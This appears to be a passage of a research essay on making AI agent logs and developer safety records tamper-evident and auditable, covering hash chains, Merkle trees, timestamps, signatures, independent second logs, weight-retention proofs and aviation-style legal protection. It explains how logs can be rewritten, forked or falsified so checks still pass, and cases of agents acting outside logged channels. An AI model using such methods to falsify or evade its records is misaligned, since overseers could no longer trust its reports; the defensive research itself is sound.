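| 1 | 58 | 373 | 58 | 373 |
| 2 | 71 | 23 | 71 | 23 |
| 3 | 62 | 829 | 26 | 554 |
| 4 | 65 | 931 | 65 | 94 |

Suppose an employee changes record 3 from 62 to 26 and nothing else. Anyone who recalculates the chain will get a hash of 554 for that record, but the stored hash is still 829. If the employee also changes the stored hash to 554, the hash stored for record 4 is wrong, because it is 931 and should now be 94. But if the employee replaces that as well, the log is consistent again, and nobody could find the change by examining the log alone. A computer can rewrite millions of real hashes this way in seconds.

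An outsider who had received the latest hash, 931, before the change would catch the employee, because the log now ends in 94. The outsider doesn't need to have seen any of the scores. The outsider would also notice if records 3 and 4 were cut off the end of the log, even though the remaining chain would be consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, likewise concludes that only an outside copy of the latest hash can expose a privileged user who rewrites the whole log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to append-only logs. If the company runs such a log itself, outsiders still have to trust the company.

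In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these attacks on a simulated log of 10,000 agent actions. A hash chain alone detected edits at nine of ten positions. It missed an edit to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. It also detected none of ten forks, in which someone keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people. Comparing the forked logs with hashes on a public blockchain detected all ten.

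A developer can send out one hash that covers many records. A Merkle tree hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. A single 32-byte hash could cover all 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned. To prove later that a particular transcript was among them, Anthropic would need to supply about 29 other hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

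A hash reveals practically nothing about a long transcript, but short records are less safe. Anyone could identify a test score from its hash by hashing every number from 0 to 100 and looking for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

### Outside timestamps and signatures

Storing a hash outside the company also helps to establish dates. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explain that proving a document existed before a certain time requires using the document to cause an event that other people can observe. Surety combines its customers' document fingerprints into one hash each week and prints it in The New York Times, as described in its *Our Technology*. To change a document afterwards without anyone noticing, a forger would have to replace the newspaper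 in every library.

If a developer lodged the hash of its safety results on 3 March and managers approved the release on 5 March, the company could prove that the results existed before the approval. To prove that a document was not written before a certain date, the developer would have to include something in it that nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices.

Timestamps can remain valid after the methods that produced them become unsafe. A description of the scheme from DIMACS, a mathematics and computer science centre at Rutgers University, recommends timestamping the document and its old certificate together using a newer method. If someone later breaks the old method, the new certificate still shows that the document existed at the original date. A developer that keeps release decisions permanently would need to renew their timestamps before each method became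 unsafe.

Publishing hashes in newspapers is slow, so most current systems use an online timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. The system in *NovaFabric* (2026), for example, seals each agent session with a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that posting one hash for every 100 actions to a low-cost blockchain would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 actions. If an agent takes one action a second, an intruder could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds or so of its records without contradicting a posted hash. They think a public blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance whom to trust. A developer and its regulator can agree in advance, so an ordinary timestamping service would probably be enough.

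Digital signatures add evidence of who made an entry. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Calculating a hash requires no secret, so an agent that can write to a log can also recalculate the chain. It can't forge the signatures if a separate logging program holds the key on a machine the agent can't reach. But the logging program has to observe the commands the computer actually runs. If it only signs the agent's report of them, it will put valid signatures on falsified tool calls like those in the attack on Hugging Face.

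### Why an intact log can still be false or incomplete

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain would expose log entries that were false from the start. They used aider, an AI coding tool with a harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain and then made the harness write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed every check in all 28 runs.

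Sequence numbers can reveal some omissions. The system in *aiAuthZ* numbers every log entry, and its checking program reports any gap. If a log goes from 42 to 44, entry 43 has probably been removed. But an action that bypassed the logging software never received a number, so its absence leaves no gap.

An investigator needs a second log, written by someone else, to find actions missing from the first. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a company that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log is signed and intact and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server's log lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao would leave the question open until another record showed which program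 had sent the email.

Zhao also proves that confirming such a claim takes more evidence than refuting it. An email that the agent certainly sent refutes the claim if a complete approval log has no approval for it. To confirm the claim, the company needs independent records that would have revealed any unapproved email. Without them, no method of reading the evidence can distinguish a history in which the agent sent only approved emails from one in which it also sent an unapproved email that no independent system recorded.

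Dai and colleagues built a second log outside the harness that recorded all traffic to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. They then compared the two logs to find events that the harness's log may have omitted or invented. On 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and its check for inventions raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs. On a different set of runs, a Claude model that read only the harness's logs detected 49% of the alterations.

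The comparison also exposed an unplanned fault. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar omission occurred in 19 of 28 runs, though each log looked complete.

A second log can repeat the first one's errors if both draw on the same source. In a further experiment, the researchers changed failed test results to passes before either the model or the harness's log received them, so the false results also appeared in the record of model traffic. Only the separate record of how each program had ended revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

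Someone also has to check the second log for tampering. The researchers compared theirs with the model provider's copies of 708 calls and found them identical. That check would be much weaker at OpenAI or Anthropic, because a developer testing its own model is also the model's provider. An outside testing company or the owner of the network would be a better second source, if it keeps its logs long enough.

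### Proving that model weights still exist

Nobody outside Anthropic can currently verify that the company is keeping its promise to preserve its models' weights. Depositing a copy elsewhere would provide proof, but it would also give thieves another target. In 2007 the cryptographers Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski described an alternative, a proof of retrievability, which lets the holder of a file show that it still has the file without handing it over.

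In a simple version, Anthropic might divide a 2 TB checkpoint into two million blocks of 1 MB, build a Merkle tree and register its root with an outside archive. Once a year, the archive would pick 460 blocks at random, and Anthropic would return them with the hashes that link them to the root. If 1% of the blocks were missing, the archive would have a 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 99%, chance of discovering this. The choice of blocks must be unpredictable, or Anthropic could keep only the ones it expected the archive to request.

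This sampling would probably miss the loss of only a few blocks, so the company can store redundant data from which to rebuild a small missing part. More elaborate methods replace the blocks with a short mathematical answer, so the company can avoid revealing any weights, even to the archive.

These proofs show only that the company still has the file it registered, which could be two terabytes of zeros. An auditor would therefore have to load the file when the company registers it and check that it behaves like the released model. The proofs also don't show that anyone could still run the model, so the company would need to register the software in the same way and, if the file is encrypted, show that the key still works.

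### Graded access

Investigators rarely all need to see everything. METR divides its company data into four categories of sensitivity, which could be adapted for an AI developer's records:

| METR's category | What METR includes | Possible equivalent after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Published transcripts and results | The developer's public report |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts from public models | Transcripts of a released model's safety tests |
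| Sensitive model access | Outputs from private models; hidden chains of thought | Transcripts of a research model that attacked another company |
| Highly sensitive | Model designs, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | Training records and staff messages about the incident |

METR uses these categories for security. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a separate six-level scale for confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can read its outputs, and everyone refers to it by a codename such as "playful-panda".

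Labels don't protect a record that someone has put in the wrong place. In May 2026 METR discovered that a fault in its public transcript viewer could have exposed a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but it also contained some sensitive data. Attackers had probed the same part of the system, though METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or taken anything. An archive should therefore restrict access to its sensitive stores and also search the less protected ones for misplaced sensitive records.

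*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels and ties access to how much confidence an audit is meant to provide. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two unachievable for now.

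For sensitive material, they suggest secure rooms at the company, monitored laptops, and "clean teams" of people who can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that access would create a conflict of interest. To catch selective disclosure, auditors would sample logs at random and track computing power for signs of undisclosed models. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

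Investigators may be able to learn from records without reading them. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run classifiers over training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred in training. The developer could run the investigator's classifier on its own machines and release only the counts and a few examples. An independent party would still have to check that the developer had run it on the complete data.

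Encrypting entries separately makes it possible to show an auditor only the relevant ones. In the Agent Flight Recorder, each action has its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive three keys and verify those entries against the lodged hash. The *aiAuthZ* system erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so private data can be removed and the chain still passes its checks. Whether this meets a legal duty to erase personal data depends on the country and on what the remaining details reveal.

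### Do better records mainly help plaintiffs?

A complete transcript can help a developer defeat an unjustified claim, though the developer might object to paying for a record that also makes justified claims against it easier to win.

The objection is strongest for records that people choose to write, because software logs an agent's commands whether or not anyone fears a lawsuit. Protecting every record from use in lawsuits would therefore go much further than necessary. Aviation law provides a model for protecting some records while leaving others available.

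### How aviation law protects safety records

Cockpit voice recorders capture pilots' private conversation as well as evidence of what went wrong. US law forbids the NTSB to publish the recordings but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of the other factual reports.

People suing over a crash normally can't get the recording through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from others. Under the U.S. Code, a judge can allow it after reviewing the recording in private, but only if the available transcript isn't enough for a fair trial and the recording is needed for one. The judge must then restrict its use to that case. If the recording becomes evidence, it stays under seal.

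The law also bars any part of an NTSB accident report from use in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. The NTSB's regulations apply this bar to the report in which the board determines the probable cause, but lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports. A jury may therefore learn from a factual report that four bolts were missing from a door plug, but the claimant can't use the board's report to prove who was to blame.

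Other countries protect similar records under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Mondaq's *The disclosure of data arising from accident investigations* explains that the annex covers witness statements and investigators' opinions, among other records. Authorities may release these only if the benefit outweighs the harm to present and future investigations. South Africa has written this test into its Civil Aviation Regulations. Australian legislation published by ATSB, the country's transport safety investigator, goes further by making it a crime to disclose cockpit recordings, even to a court, outside listed exceptions. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

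*Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation*, from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, explains that if people use safety information for purposes other than safety, less of it may be available in future. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the warnings that people decided not to give.

Guidance without legal force may achieve little. After a Spanair jet crashed in Madrid in 2008, someone leaked the final cockpit recording to the Spanish media. A lawyer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation argued that judges will ignore international guidance unless a law requires them to follow it. A developer's promise to treat internal safety reports as confidential would similarly give its staff little protection from a court order.

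New technology can also weaken the protection. In May 2026, NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* reported that people had used AI to reconstruct cockpit sound, in one case in about ten minutes, from spectrograms (images of sound frequencies) that the NTSB had published after a UPS crash. The NTSB temporarily took its public files on every investigation offline. A developer that publishes charts or summaries of private transcripts should test whether someone could recover the originals from them.

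### What such protection would cost

Protecting safety records makes other kinds of accountability harder. Families who can't use the NTSB's conclusions have to pay their own experts to establish the cause again, and a jury may reach a different answer. Prosecutors can also face delays. After a helicopter crash off Shetland killed four people in 2013, British air accident investigators refused to give a prosecutor the flight recorder without a court order, according to Scottish Courts and Tribunals' *Frank Mulholland QC the Lord Advocate*. A judge granted the order in 2015, almost two years after the crash.

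Barring records from court could harm claimants much more after AI incidents than after plane crashes. Someone suing over a plane crash may have wreckage, radar data and witnesses to rely on, but someone harmed by an AI agent may have only the developer's logs. If the law kept those logs out of court, many justified claims would fail.

US aviation law limits legal discovery of cockpit voice and video recordings, but not of data from the flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and altitude. Agents' transcripts, network logs and checkpoints are closer to flight data, so courts should be able to obtain them. A model's chain of thought may read like cockpit conversation, but it doesn't need the same protection, because there is no person to encourage to speak freely.

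Staff interviews with an independent investigator, voluntary reports of near misses and the investigator's conclusions about cause have a better claim to protection. Release decisions and the messages behind them should stay available to courts, because they may be the only evidence that a company knew of a danger. Some engineers may still write less, knowing that courts could read their messages. A law could reduce this effect by letting them report concerns confidentially to an outside body, and by withdrawing a company's protection if it destroyed the underlying logs.
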